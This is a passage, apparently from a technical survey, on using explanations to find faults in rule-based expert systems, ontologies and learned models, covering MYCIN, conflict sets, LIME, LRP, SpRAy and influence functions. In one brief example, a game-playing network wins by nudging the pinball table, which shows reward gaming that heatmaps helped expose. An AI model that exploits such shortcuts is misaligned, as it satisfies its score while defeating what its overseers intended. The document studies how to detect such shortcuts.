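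Other rules concealed their purpose in the way their clauses fitted together. RULE535 links alcoholism to two kinds of bacteria, and its premise has five clauses:

1. The infection is meningitis.
2. There is only circumstantial evidence about the organism.
3. The meningitis is bacterial.
4. The patient is older than 17.
5. The patient is an alcoholic.

Only the last clause is the medical evidence the rule is about. The first three set the context and make MYCIN establish it in a sensible order. The age clause is there because the rule's author assumed that children are not alcoholics, so MYCIN need not ask about alcoholism when the patient is a child. In a trace, all five look like medical conditions. Someone revising the rule could easily conclude that alcoholism matters less in a 16-year-old, or swap two clauses and unintentionally change the order of MYCIN's questions. The order of the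 rules themselves mostly reflected when people had entered them, and a trace does not show whether an order was deliberate.

Clancey (1982) reports in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* that people who had not written the rules found them difficult to modify. When he and a colleague rebuilt the knowledge base as a new system, NEOMYCIN, they needed many hours with the people who wrote the rules to work out what the rules were for. He sorts the knowledge missing from the rules into three kinds: strategy (the plan for ordering goals), structure (categories such as common and unusual causes of a disease) and support (the facts that justify a rule).

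Stating the general idea behind a rule can also make an error easier to see. MYCIN's RULE500 uses the protein level in the spinal fluid to judge the type of meningitis, with a table of eighteen certainty factors spread over five ranges. An expert summarised it for Clancey by saying that a level below 40 suggests a viral infection and one above 100 suggests a bacterial or fungal infection or tuberculosis. If one of the eighteen factors had the wrong sign, a reader would have a good chance of noticing it with this summary, but little to compare it with if they had only the table.

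William Swartout reached a similar conclusion while working on the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, a program that helped doctors adjust doses of a heart drug. His *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* observes that most explanation facilities translate a program's code, or a trace of it, into English. These translations can describe what the program did but not why it was reasonable. Programmers need that knowledge to write the program, but it does not appear in the finished code. *XPLAIN* (Swartout, 1983) therefore presents a system that generates the program from medical facts and general principles, recording each step for use in explanations.

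In *Explainable Expert Systems*, Paris describes a successor that extended this approach. One demonstration gave advice on improving Lisp programs, such as replacing the command `setq` with `setf`. The system derived this recommendation from a principle and two facts, whereas an ordinary expert system would have stored it as a bare rule. The principle was to apply changes that improve the characteristic the user cares about, such as ease of maintenance. The facts were that a change makes a program easier to maintain if the new command has a more general use than the old one, and that `setf` can assign values to more kinds of variable than `setq`.

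Paris acknowledges that some programmers will disagree with the recommendation. The recorded derivation lets them identify the step they disagree with. Few would dispute that `setf` is more general, but some may well dispute that a more general command makes a program easier to maintain. If they are right, the developer should correct that definition and recheck every other recommendation that depends on it.

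Davis had suggested an easier option, in which programmers annotate their code with what they mean each part to do. Lisp's CAR operation, for example, returns the first element of a list, but inside a loop the programmer may mean "the next element". However, someone can change the code without updating the annotation. XPLAIN and its successor avoid this problem by generating the program from stated reasons, but somebody first has to state them. That is hard, because the physicians Clancey questioned often could not say why the rules they followed were correct. The stated reasons can also be wrong, and the system's explanation will then accurately describe a bad principle.

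### The right level of detail

TEIRESIAS explained MYCIN by replaying what it had done, and *Explanation* sets out three conditions for such a replay to be useful. Davis illustrates them with a chess program:

- The account must be detailed enough. "Picked the best choice" explains almost nothing, because it leaves out how the program chose. An account of how it searched through possible moves and scored the resulting positions might help.
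- The account must be at a high enough level. A list of the numbers that the computer moved between its registers would be accurate, but nobody could see any chess in it.
- The account must be complete enough to explain all of the program's behaviour. If the search also changed things elsewhere in the program, an explanation that covered only the search would leave some moves unaccounted for.

Davis thought that the use of a single rule in MYCIN met all three conditions reasonably well, because experts had written the rules in steps that made sense to them. He admitted some gaps in completeness. Rule authors had sometimes arranged clauses to influence the order in which MYCIN worked, and the system did not record which rules they had arranged this way.

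Davis did not expect every program to have a level of detail suitable for explanation. Replaying the arithmetic in a model of an electrical network would teach a reader little about the physics. He also doubted that any level of detail would help a physician understand a program that diagnosed diseases by calculating probabilities, since physicians do not reason that way. This is a serious problem for learned models, many of which only do arithmetic.

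Even for rule-based systems, traces suited builders better than most users. Gilbert lists four faults in early traces. They were organized like the knowledge base rather than the way the reader thinks. They were long-winded because they included internal arithmetic and repeated deductions. They often gave minute detail when the user wanted an overview. They also were not adapted to what the user already knew.

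Gilbert also gives a reason why these traces could still help with debugging. A trace describes one case, so a reader who wants to learn something general from it must work out which features of the case mattered. That requires some knowledge of the rules behind the trace, which the engineer who maintains the knowledge base has but the typical user lacks.

### Something the reader can change

An explanation should lead to something the reader can change, so that a reader who has found a fault also knows what to do about it. This was usually a rule in MYCIN, and it is a line of code in the Whyline. Ko and Myers give the example of a painting program that drew strokes in the wrong colour. The user clicks on a stroke, asks why it has that colour, and follows the answer back to the instruction that created the colour. That instruction took its value for blue from the green slider, so the user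 can see both the mistake and the correction in one place. In an earlier study, people without the tool took a median of 10 minutes to find this bug, mostly by searching the code for the word "color".

An explanation can meet the other four requirements without being actionable. If a doctor learns that MYCIN misjudged a patient because of a fault in the program that applies the rules, the doctor can reject the advice but cannot fix the program. Todd Kulesza and colleagues later made actionable explanations one of their principles for systems that ordinary users can correct.

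### Where the requirements conflict

The sharpest conflict is between completeness and brevity. A more complete explanation is more likely to contain the fault, but people are less likely to read far enough to find it. Ko and Myers found that people treated the Whyline's answers like web search results, asking a different question if the first few events did not look useful.

Designers therefore leave out information where they don't expect defects, at the risk of hiding one. When a Java Whyline user asks where a value came from, the tool skips methods that only passed the value along and shows the code that computed it. Ko and Myers acknowledge that a skipped method could contain the bug, and the user can hold down a key to display the skipped steps. MYCIN's ordinary explanations carried a similar risk because they left out failed rules.

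Tailoring an explanation to its reader can also hide defects. Gilbert describes BLAH, a system from 1980 that kept a list of what it assumed the user already knew and shortened its explanations by omitting those items. If the system treated a wrong fact as common knowledge, its explanations would omit that fact too.

What to leave out depends on who is reading. *Explanation* expects novices to learn from explanations, experienced users to take reassurance from them, and experts to find gaps and errors in the knowledge base. For debugging, the main division is between someone deciding whether to accept an answer and someone who has to fix the system:

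| Requirement | Someone deciding whether to accept an answer | Someone who has to fix the system |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | The reasons that decided this case | The same, plus steps taken for purely computational reasons |
| What did not happen | Why the expected answer is absent | Every rule or condition that could have produced it, and where each one failed |
| Intended behaviour | The reason for the advice | The reason for each part of the rule or code, including its order |
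| Level of detail | A short account in the terms of the subject | Enough detail to reach a single rule or line of code |
| Something to change | A mistaken input, or the decision to follow the advice | The rule, fact, data or code at fault |

One compromise is to start with a short explanation and let the reader ask for more. TEIRESIAS had an EXPLAIN command that repeated the same stretch of reasoning in smaller steps, and the Whyline's follow-up questions serve a similar purpose. However, readers who find the short version convincing won't ask for more, so that version has to contain some sign of the fault.

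## How can a program find the statements responsible for a contradiction?

Shortening an explanation usually risks cutting out the fault, except in systems whose knowledge consists of statements in formal logic. If some of these statements contradict each other, a program can find a small set that cannot all be true, so at least one statement in that set must be false.

### Conflict sets and diagnoses

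A set of statements entails a conclusion if the conclusion must be true whenever all the statements are. Programs called reasoners check this. Much of the research on debugging with reasoners concerns ontologies, formal vocabularies that define the kinds of things in a domain and how they relate.

Peñaloza (2020), in *Axiom Pinpointing*, defines a justification as a minimal set of statements that entails a given conclusion, meaning that no smaller part of the set would do. A minimal conflict set is a justification for a contradiction. Consider a small knowledge base about a penguin called Tux, where "birds fly" means that all birds fly, without exception:

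| | Statement | In the flying conflict? | In the mascot conflict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | Penguins are birds | Yes | Yes |
| a2 | Birds fly | Yes | No |
| a3 | Penguins do not fly | Yes | No |
| a4 | Tux is a penguin | Yes | Yes |
| a5 | Penguins are mascots | No | Yes |
| a6 | Mascots are not birds | No | Yes |

The flying conflict, {a1, a2, a3, a4}, entails that Tux both flies and does not fly. The mascot conflict, {a1, a4, a5, a6}, entails that Tux both is and is not a bird. These are the only minimal conflict sets.

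A diagnosis is a set of statements whose removal ends every contradiction, and it is minimal if it has no unnecessary members. In *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles*, Reiter (1987) proved that the minimal diagnoses are exactly the minimal sets that contain at least one member of every minimal conflict set. Mathematicians call these minimal hitting sets. A diagnosis must include a member of each conflict set because any conflict set left intact still produces a contradiction.

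Reiter developed the theory for devices, where the suspect statements are assumptions that each component works. One of his examples is a circuit of five logic gates that adds three binary digits and gets both output digits wrong. Gates X1 and X2 cannot both be working, and X1, A2 and O1 cannot all be working. So either X1 is faulty, or X2 is faulty along with either A2 or O1.

The penguin example has six minimal diagnoses: {a1}, {a4}, {a2, a5}, {a2, a6}, {a3, a5} and {a3, a6}. Some are better repairs than others. Removing a4 ends the contradictions only because it removes the one known penguin, and the remaining statements still entail that no penguin can exist. Ontology engineers call such an ontology incoherent. If they require coherence as well as consistency, {a4} is no longer a diagnosis.

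### Finding the conflicts

The simplest way to find a minimal conflict set is to start with a contradictory set and try removing each statement in turn. After each removal, the program has the reasoner check whether the remaining statements are still contradictory. If they aren't, the program puts the statement back. After one check per statement, the statements left form a minimal conflict set.

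When the program tests the penguin statements in order, it puts a1 back because both conflicts depend on it. It leaves out a2 and a3 because the mascot conflict remains without them, then puts back a4, a5 and a6. The four statements it keeps form the mascot conflict. Testing in the opposite order, from a6 to a1, produces the flying conflict instead.

One check per statement is slow for a large knowledge base. Ulrich Junker's QuickXplain method (2004) speeds up the search by splitting the statements into blocks. If the first 500 of 1,000 statements are contradictory by themselves, a single check is enough to discard the other 500. Users can also rank the statements by importance, and QuickXplain then looks for a conflict made up of the most important ones.

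A program can compute diagnoses without listing all the conflict sets first. Reiter's method starts from one conflict set and tries removing each member in turn. If a contradiction remains, the method finds another conflict set among the remaining statements and branches again. If it starts from the flying conflict, removing a1 or a4 is enough, but removing a2 or a3 leaves the mascot conflict, so it must also remove a5 or a6. Greiner, Smith and Wilkerson later corrected the published version, which could miss some diagnoses. *Model-Based Diagnosis with Multiple Observations* (2025) applies the same theory of diagnosis to C programs and cites earlier work on spreadsheets.

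The number of justifications can grow exponentially. Peñaloza illustrates this with a network of one-way links, where each link is a statement and each route from start to finish is a justification for "the finish is reachable". With n stages and two alternatives at each, there are 2ⁿ routes (over a million for twenty stages), so no algorithm can list them all quickly as n grows.

*Union and Intersection of all Justifications* (2021) proposes computing two summaries instead: the statements that appear in at least one justification, and those that appear in all of them. In the worst case, computing the second summary takes no longer than finding a single justification by repeated checks. The second summary is also useful for repair, because removing any one of its statements blocks every justification. For the contradictions about Tux, it consists of a1 and a4.

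### Narrowing the diagnoses with questions

Someone must still choose among the diagnoses. If an expert confirms that penguins are birds (a1) and that Tux is a penguin (a4), four of the six diagnoses remain, each pairing a2 or a3 with a5 or a6. The program can then ask whether all birds fly. If the answer is no, a2 is false, which leaves {a2, a5} and {a2, a6}. If the answer is yes, a2 is correct, so a3 must be false, which leaves {a3, a5} and {a3, a6}. Asking whether penguins are mascots would then decide between the two remaining diagnoses.

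The question does not have to repeat a statement from the knowledge base. The question "Does Tux fly?" would split the four diagnoses in the same way and may be easier to answer.

OntoDebug, a plug-in for the ontology editor Protégé, chooses such questions automatically. *Are Query-Based Ontology Debuggers Really Helping Knowledge Engineers?* (Rodler, Jannach and colleagues, 2019) compares this approach with an older one in which users write their own test cases, statements that the corrected ontology must or must not entail. Twenty-three master's students debugged two ontologies, one with each approach. The researchers had planted faults that gave each ontology more than 1,000 possible diagnoses at the start.

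| | Answering the tool's questions | Writing test cases |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 24.9 minutes | 34.0 minutes |
| Average mouse clicks | 64 | 139 |
| Questions or test cases needed to isolate the correct diagnosis (average) | 11.6 | 13.1 |
| Faulty statements found | 91.3% | 89.1% |
| Participants who found every fault | 17 of 23 | 16 of 23 |

The questions saved time and effort, but the small difference in faults found was not statistically significant. The number of questions was close to the expected number, since halving a list of 1,000 about ten times leaves one item. Everyone in the experiment used a debugger, so the experiment cannot show how much either approach improves on reading the ontology unaided.

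### Whether people understand the results

Question-based debugging is sure to reach the correct diagnosis only if every answer is right, and about a quarter of these students made at least one mistake. In an earlier experiment by the same team, 29 students wrote test cases to find five planted faults. Of the test cases for statements that must not follow, 24% were wrong, compared with 10% of those for statements that must follow.

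The earlier experiment also tested whether people recognise the right diagnosis when they see it. For 14 students, the correct diagnosis was always among the top three on the screen, and they were told to mark it as soon as they spotted it. Only 5 of them found it, about the same proportion as in the group that had it further down the list (5 of 15). Participants were also overconfident. Their average confidence was 83%, but only 34% had found all five faults.

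There is less evidence about justifications themselves. Rodler and colleagues describe a test from Aditya Kalyanpur's 2006 doctoral thesis, in which 12 students with at least nine months' experience of ontologies debugged ontologies with and without tool support. The results suggested that justifications were essential for locating faults, but the group was too small for statistical significance. Another study they describe, with 14 undergraduates, found that some justifications were easy to understand and others hard, but it was too small to establish why.

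A short justification can still be difficult. Consider these four statements:

- Anything that offers only courses is a teaching unit.
- Teaching units are departments.
- Anything that offers something is a department.
- No student is a department.

Together, the four statements entail that students cannot exist. In the logic of ontologies, "offers only courses" is also true of anything that offers nothing, so anything that offers nothing is a teaching unit and therefore a department. Since anything that offers something is also a department, everything is a department. Someone who doesn't realize that "offers only courses" includes things that offer nothing could study all four statements without seeing the problem.

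Rodler and colleagues found related difficulties when they asked students to match formal statements with English translations. Students gave the correct translation an average confidence score of 0.95 for easy patterns and 0.55 for hard ones. Negation and nested expressions caused the most trouble.

### Putting conflicts into words

Language models could help by translating justifications into ordinary prose. The safest arrangement so far leaves the logic to a solver. *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces* (Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues, 2026) applies this arrangement to a program that plans university degrees. When a student asks why a course is not in semester 4, the system adds the requirements that the course be in semester 4 and that the plan be at least as good as the current one. If no such plan exists, a solver extracts a minimal conflict set, and the language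 model GPT-4o explains it. This makes a why-not question manageable, because the answer contains only constraints that block the student's suggestion.

The solver was necessary because GPT-4o gave a wrong explanation without it. When the researchers asked GPT-4o directly why a programming course was not in semester 3, it replied that placing it there would violate the prerequisites of other courses. But semester 3 would have been just as good, and the solver correctly found no conflict.

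Even when given a correct conflict set, the model left out some of the constraints. With a plain list of them, its explanations included 64% on average for degree plans and 69% for project schedules. When the prompt also described how the constraints were connected, this rose to 84% and 85%. The remaining omissions matter for debugging because removing any one constraint from a minimal conflict set leaves the others compatible. An incomplete explanation therefore doesn't show a contradiction, and the omitted constraint may be the mistake. Lera-Leri and colleagues did not test the explanations on users.

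In *Large Language Model for OWL Proofs*, Yang, Chen and Sattler (2026) had language models pick out the statements that entail a conclusion, simplify them, and write a step-by-step proof. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, did well on conclusions that follow from a simple chain but struggled with more intricate patterns. It also did worse when irrelevant statements were added. On a large medical ontology, about 74% of its answers contained a fully correct proof in the required format when there was one irrelevant statement for each relevant one, but only about 35% did when there were twenty for each relevant one. These are 2025 models, and newer ones may do better, but a real ontology can contain hundreds of thousands of irrelevant statements.

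The one test with people, reported in *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu, 2025), was small but encouraging. It involved experts in fields such as law and ethics who write rules for robots. One rule might tell a care robot to call emergency support when a user falls, while another forbids the call if the emergency is minor. A checking program finds such clashes but reports them as a cryptic sequence of events. Two groups each tried to fix one set of rules with a language model's help and another without it. Both groups resolved all four problems with help, but only two of four without it in 25 minutes. The model also suggested repairs, which may have helped as much as its explanations did.

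Suggested repairs also need checking. The computer scientist Angela Bonifati reported that the repairs language models proposed for inconsistent databases of linked facts were often in a valid format but rarely correct (*LLM+Graph@VLDB'2025 Workshop Summary*, 2026).

### What logic cannot settle

A conflict set shows which statements clash, but not which one is false. *Dealing with Inconsistency for Reasoning over Knowledge Graphs* (2025) gives the example of adding "robots are persons" to a knowledge base that already classes robots as equipment and says that no equipment is a person. The knowledge base becomes contradictory as soon as it contains a robot. A human reader will blame the new statement, but deleting "no equipment is a person" would restore consistency just as well.

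The survey reports that some debuggers rank statements by how many contradictions they are involved in. This can be misleading. In the penguin example, a1 and a4 would rank highest, even though they are the two statements an expert would most readily confirm.

A consistent knowledge base can still be wrong. Choosing the diagnosis {a3, a6}, for example, would produce a consistent knowledge base that entails that Tux can fly. In Reiter's theory, if the observations agree with the system's description, the only diagnosis is that nothing is wrong. Ontologies have the same problem when their formal statements do not match what their authors meant. An ontology that defined herbivores as animals that eat some plants would count bears as herbivores without producing a contradiction. *VSPO* (2025) notes that standard reasoners typically miss such mismatches and trains a language model to write questions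 that would expose them.

A test case can turn a wrong conclusion into a conflict. If the user states that "Tux flies" must not follow, the debugger can trace the conclusion back to a1, a2 and a4. But the user has to think of the test, just as the expert using TEIRESIAS had to know that *Pseudomonas* was wrong.

Missing statements are even harder to fix, because deleting statements cannot supply them. Rodler and colleagues explain that when a required conclusion does not follow from the knowledge base, the debugger cannot determine how to extend it properly, so one strategy is to add the conclusion itself. For patient 281, that would have meant recording the organism's category as a standalone fact, which would not help with the next patient.

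MYCIN's rules would not have suited this method. Peñaloza's definitions assume that adding a statement never removes a conclusion, but adding RULE383 removed the conclusion *Pseudomonas*, because RULE184 applied only while the category was unknown.

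## How do explanations expose defects in models learned from data?

A doctor can accept or reject MYCIN's rules one at a time, but most learned models contain nothing comparable. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes a neural network with 6,963,081 parameters, trained to read chest X-rays. The network makes a prediction by multiplying and adding millions of these numbers, none of which corresponds to a medical statement anyone could check.

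*Techniques for Interpretable Machine Learning* (Du, Liu and Hu, 2018) describes two ways around this problem. Developers can train a model that is simple enough to read, though it may be less accurate, or they can keep a complex model and produce explanations afterwards that only approximate what it does. These later explanations show narrower things, such as which parts of an input or which training examples mattered, rather than recovering hidden rules. Each kind reveals some defects better than others.

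### Scoring the parts of an input

Feature attribution scores how much each part of an input contributed to the output. Consider a made-up classifier that tells wolves from huskies with this formula:

score = 0.4 × shape + 1.5 × snow

Shape is +1 for a wolf and −1 for a husky. Snow is 1 if the photo contains snow and 0 if it doesn't. A positive score means "wolf".

| Photo | From shape | From snow | Score | Prediction |
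|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf in snow | +0.4 | +1.5 | 1.9 | Wolf (right) |
| Husky in snow | −0.4 | +1.5 | 1.1 | Wolf (wrong) |
| Wolf on grass | +0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | Wolf (right) |
| Husky on grass | −0.4 | 0 | −0.4 | Husky (right) |

The attributions show that the classifier got the husky in snow wrong because the snow outweighed the animal's shape. It got the wolf in snow right, so nobody would have a reason to question the prediction, yet 1.5 of the 1.9 points came from the background. If the test photos showed only wolves in snow and huskies on grass, the classifier would get every one right, and its accuracy would not reveal the defect.

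The first attribution methods for images used the gradient, ∂f/∂xᵢ, the rate at which the output f changes with feature xᵢ. In this example, the gradient is 0.4 for shape and 1.5 for snow in all four photos. This correctly shows that the classifier is sensitive to snow, but the snow gradient is 1.5 even for the husky on grass, where snow contributed nothing. Lapuschkin and colleagues conclude that gradients describe how a prediction would vary, rather than what produced it.

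They use layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) instead, which divides up the output itself. LRP starts from the network's output and works backwards one layer at a time. Each neuron passes its relevance R back to the neurons that fed it, in proportion to their contributions:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) × Rⱼ

Here zᵢⱼ is what neuron i contributed to neuron j in the next layer. Since every neuron passes back exactly what it received, the pixel scores add up to the output, just as the two contributions in the table add up to the score. Colouring each pixel by its score produces a heatmap.

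LRP needs access to the inside of the model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which only needs to run the model. It works in four steps:

1. Divide the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as words or patches of similar pixels.
2. Make many copies of the input, each with some parts removed at random.
3. Run the model on every copy and record the outputs.
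4. Fit a simple linear model that predicts the outputs from the parts that are present, giving more weight to copies that are close to the original.

In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

Σ πₓ(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g)

where f is the model to be explained, z is an altered copy of the input x, and z′ lists the parts that the copy still contains. The weight πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²) falls as the distance D between the copy and the original grows, and σ sets how fast it falls. The penalty Ω(g) rules out explanations with more than a chosen number of parts.

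The photo of the husky in snow scores 1.1 intact, −0.4 without the snow, 1.5 without the animal, and 0 without either. A linear model fitted to these four scores gives −0.4 to the animal and 1.5 to the snow, which are their true contributions. The fit is exact only because this classifier is itself linear. For a real network, a linear fit is accurate at best for inputs close to the one being explained. Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on simple models that used at most ten known features for any prediction, and it recovered more than 90% of those features.

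LRP heatmaps and LIME work best on defects that involve a specific part of the input. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia photos as "retro". No single patch of the photo can explain this prediction, because the tint covers the whole photo.

### The husky experiment

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a defective wolf-or-husky classifier on 20 photos in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 other photos, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal.

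The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. They first saw ten predictions without explanations. Eight were correct, but the classifier labeled one husky in snow as a wolf and one wolf without snow as a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world and how they thought it distinguished the two animals. They then saw the same photos with LIME explanations, which highlighted the patches that most influenced each prediction, and answered the same questions again.

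| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations clearly helped students name the cause. It is less certain that they helped students notice that something was wrong, since 17 of the 27 already distrusted the classifier after seeing two errors in ten predictions. No control group answered the questions twice without explanations, and being asked again after seeing highlighted snow is itself a hint. The experiment also didn't include a sound classifier for comparison, so it can't show whether the explanations would have caused false alarms.

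Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, list both the snow and the horse photographs' source tag as popular examples of spurious correlations. The two are different kinds of evidence because the tag was in a public dataset by accident, whereas Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately put the snow in their data and knew what the explanations ought to show.

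Their other main example involved a defect they had not planted. A classifier distinguished newsgroup posts about atheism from those about Christianity with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism. On web pages about the two subjects, the classifier's accuracy was only 57.3%. A version trained without many of these words scored higher on the web pages (69.0%) but lower on the held-out posts (88.6%), so choosing between the two by held-out accuracy would have favored the one that did worse on the web pages.

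Ribeiro and colleagues also asked people without machine-learning expertise to delete suspicious words from the explanations in three rounds, and retrained the model after each round. The process took about 11 minutes and improved accuracy on the web pages. In an earlier study they cite, participants looked at many of a classifier's mistakes on the same newsgroup data without noticing the serious problems.

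### Grouping explanations to find recurring strategies

A developer who inspects heatmaps one at a time may never open the one that matters. Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), from Lapuschkin and colleagues, sorts a large number of heatmaps into groups, so that a person can look at a few examples of each. It computes an LRP heatmap for every image in a class, shrinks the heatmaps to a common size, and measures how similar they are. Delzer and Bender give one common measure of the similarity between heatmaps hᵢ and hⱼ:

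sᵢⱼ = exp(−‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

SpRAy then connects the heatmaps in a network, with stronger links between more similar ones, and applies spectral clustering, which computes a list of numbers called eigenvalues from the network. A large jump between consecutive eigenvalues suggests that the heatmaps fall into well-separated groups. In the wolf example, wolves in snow would have attributions of (0.4, 1.5) and wolves on grass (0.4, 0), so they would form two groups even though the classifier gives them all the same label.

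Applied to the horse photographs, SpRAy found four strategies for recognising a horse:

- a horse with a rider
- a source tag on an upright photo
- a source tag on a wide photo
- hurdles and other riding equipment

Lapuschkin and colleagues had already noticed the tag in individual heatmaps, so SpRAy only rediscovered it. They also tested a neural network that recognised horses well on the same benchmark. Its heatmap highlighted the horse and rider, and cutting out the tag barely changed its output.

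That network had its own defect, which SpRAy did discover. The network only accepted square images, so the developers had padded the edges of the photos. Aeroplane photos mostly have plain blue sky at the borders, and the network had learned to treat the resulting padding as a sign of an aeroplane. Lapuschkin and colleagues had inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand without noticing this. SpRAy's results for aeroplanes showed distinct groups, one of which centred on the borders. Changing the type of padding strongly affected the network's output, which supports the diagnosis.

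SpRAy doesn't label any group as defective. Hurdles, for example, are legitimate evidence if the task is to find photos likely to contain horses, but a shortcut if the task is to recognise the animal. The setting matters too. A network that played a pinball video game scored highly by repeatedly nudging the table, and its heatmaps didn't highlight the flippers. This strategy worked well in the game, but a physical machine would have ended the turn.

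*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) adapted SpRAy to larger datasets by plotting the heatmaps on a two-dimensional map for people to inspect. Delzer and Bender (2026) tested SpRAy under harder conditions, with only 800 training images per dataset and very strong spurious correlations. In one set-up, 98% of the smiling faces had a bold watermark and 98% of the others had a faint one, so only eight training images in each group broke the pattern. They used SpRAy to work out which images followed the pattern and which broke it, because many repair methods need this information. They report that it struggled with such severe imbalance and with complex features such as gender, which a classifier for blond hair could use as a shortcut. Gender shows up in beards, make-up, hairstyles and the shape of the chin, so its heatmaps do not form neat groups. The horse tag was easier to detect because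 it was visible and fairly common.

### Tracing a prediction to training examples

Attribution can show that a model used a feature, but not which training examples led it to do so. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) estimate how a prediction would change if one training example had been missing. They compute this estimate from the trained model because retraining without each example in turn would take far too long.

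The loss L measures how badly the model does on an example, and training looks for the parameters that minimise the average loss over n examples. The influence of a training example z on the loss at a test example t is

I(z, t) = −∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The gradient ∇L(z) describes how z pulls on the parameters, and ∇L(t) describes how the loss at t changes when the parameters change. H, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, measures how strongly the training data as a whole constrain the parameters in each direction. An example therefore has a large influence if the model fits it badly, or if it pulls the parameters in a direction that few other examples constrain.

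I(z, t) is the effect on the loss at t of giving z slightly more weight. Removing z means reducing its weight by 1/n, so the loss at t changes by about −I(z, t)/n. If this change is positive, training on z improved the model's prediction for t. Some papers reverse the sign. In *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), for example, a positive score means that removing the training example should lower the model's confidence in its prediction.

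The derivation assumes that training reached the minimum and that the average loss is shaped like a smooth bowl with a single lowest point. Both assumptions hold for logistic regression with suitable settings, and its estimates closely matched the results of actual retraining on images of handwritten digits. Neural networks violate these assumptions. Koh and Liang tested a small network of 2,616 parameters that had not fully converged, and still found a correlation of 0.86 between the estimated and actual changes for the 100 most influential examples. A result from such a small network is weak evidence about models with millions of parameters.

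In one experiment, Koh and Liang used influence to expose a defect that was hard to see in the model's weights. They trained a logistic regression on about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would return to hospital. The data originally included 24 children under ten, three of whom had returned. Koh and Liang removed 20 of the children who had not, so that three of the remaining four had, and the model then misclassified many children in the test set. The weight for "child" did not stand out, since 14 of the 127 features had larger weights. But when they picked a misclassified child and ranked the training patients by influence on that prediction, the four children were 30 to 40 times as influential as anyone else.

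One experiment used influence to find wrong labels in a set of 4,147 emails labelled as spam or legitimate, after a random 10% of the labels had been flipped. A simulated reviewer checked the emails and corrected any flipped labels, starting with the emails where training on the email most affected the model's loss on that same email. This repaired the dataset faster than checking emails at random or starting with those that the model fitted worst. The method still needs a reviewer who knows the right labels, as the simulated reviewer always did.

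Influence functions should be better at revealing wrong labels and rare cases than widespread spurious correlations. If hundreds of horse photographs carry the same tag, each will have little influence because removing it alone will hardly change the model. In 2017, Koh and Liang described the effect of a whole group, such as all the patients from one hospital, as an open question.

### Testing for a concept and altering the input

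Developers who already suspect snow can test for it directly with a concept activation vector (CAV). They collect photos with and without snow, and record the activations (the outputs of the neurons) in one layer of the network. They then fit a flat boundary that separates the two sets. The CAV, v, is the direction at right angles to this boundary, pointing towards snow. The network's sensitivity to snow for a photo with activations a is

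S = ∇f(a) · v

where f here is the part of the network after that layer. If S is positive, moving the activations towards "snow" raises the "wolf" score.

Delzer and Bender say the photos should usually all come from one class. If every photo with snow shows a wolf and every photo without it shows a husky, the vector v will reflect the difference between the animals as well as the snow. They also describe a 2025 correction by Pahde and colleagues, who found that noise in the activations a can tilt the boundary so that v points in the wrong direction. Pahde and colleagues instead use v = cov(a, q) / var(q), where q is 1 for photos with the concept and 0 for the others. This measures how the activations change when the concept is present, rather than which direction best separates the two sets.

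CAVs can only test an existing suspicion, because someone has to name the concept first. Sparse autoencoders extract candidate concepts from a network without labelled examples, but someone must still interpret the concepts.

A counterfactual explanation is a version of the input with the smallest meaningful change that makes the model change its answer. It needs no named concept. Removing the snow from behind the husky, for example, would change the model's output from 1.1 to −0.4. Delzer and Bender give a similar example using the watermarked faces. Asked to turn a "not smiling" prediction into "smiling", the program made the watermark bolder and left the mouth unchanged. No person would call the new image a smile, so comparing it with the original exposes the model's reliance on the watermark.

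Useful counterfactuals are difficult to generate because a tiny change that looks like random noise can also flip a network's answer, and a person would learn nothing from it. A generator therefore has to keep the image realistic while changing it as little as possible. The generator that Delzer and Bender use also blocks changes it has already made, so a second counterfactual for the same photo must reveal a different feature.

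Counterfactuals can also help with repair. In Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, a teacher checks each altered image. If the alteration changed the model's answer but not the teacher's, the method adds the image to the training data with its original label. This would add a photo of a husky without snow, but a wolf on grass that gained snow would add nothing new. Images from rare groups, such as a smiling face with a faint watermark, are more useful. In Delzer and Bender's comparison of five repair methods, Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation improved performance most consistently. In practice the teacher would be a human expert, but large experiments can use a second model without the defect instead, so the result does not show how well people would do the job.

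### Models that people can read

The readable pneumonia model that Caruana and colleagues published in 2015 calculates a patient's risk by adding up separate terms:

risk score = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

β₀ is a constant. Each fⱼ is a curve for one feature, such as age, and each fᵢⱼ covers a pair of features. The pneumonia model had 46 curves and 10 pairs. Doctors can look at every one as a graph, and changing one leaves the others as they were. Unlike LIME's output, these graphs are not an approximation, because they are the model.

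The model was also slightly more accurate than the alternatives tested. Its AUC was 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest, which is a less readable method. AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

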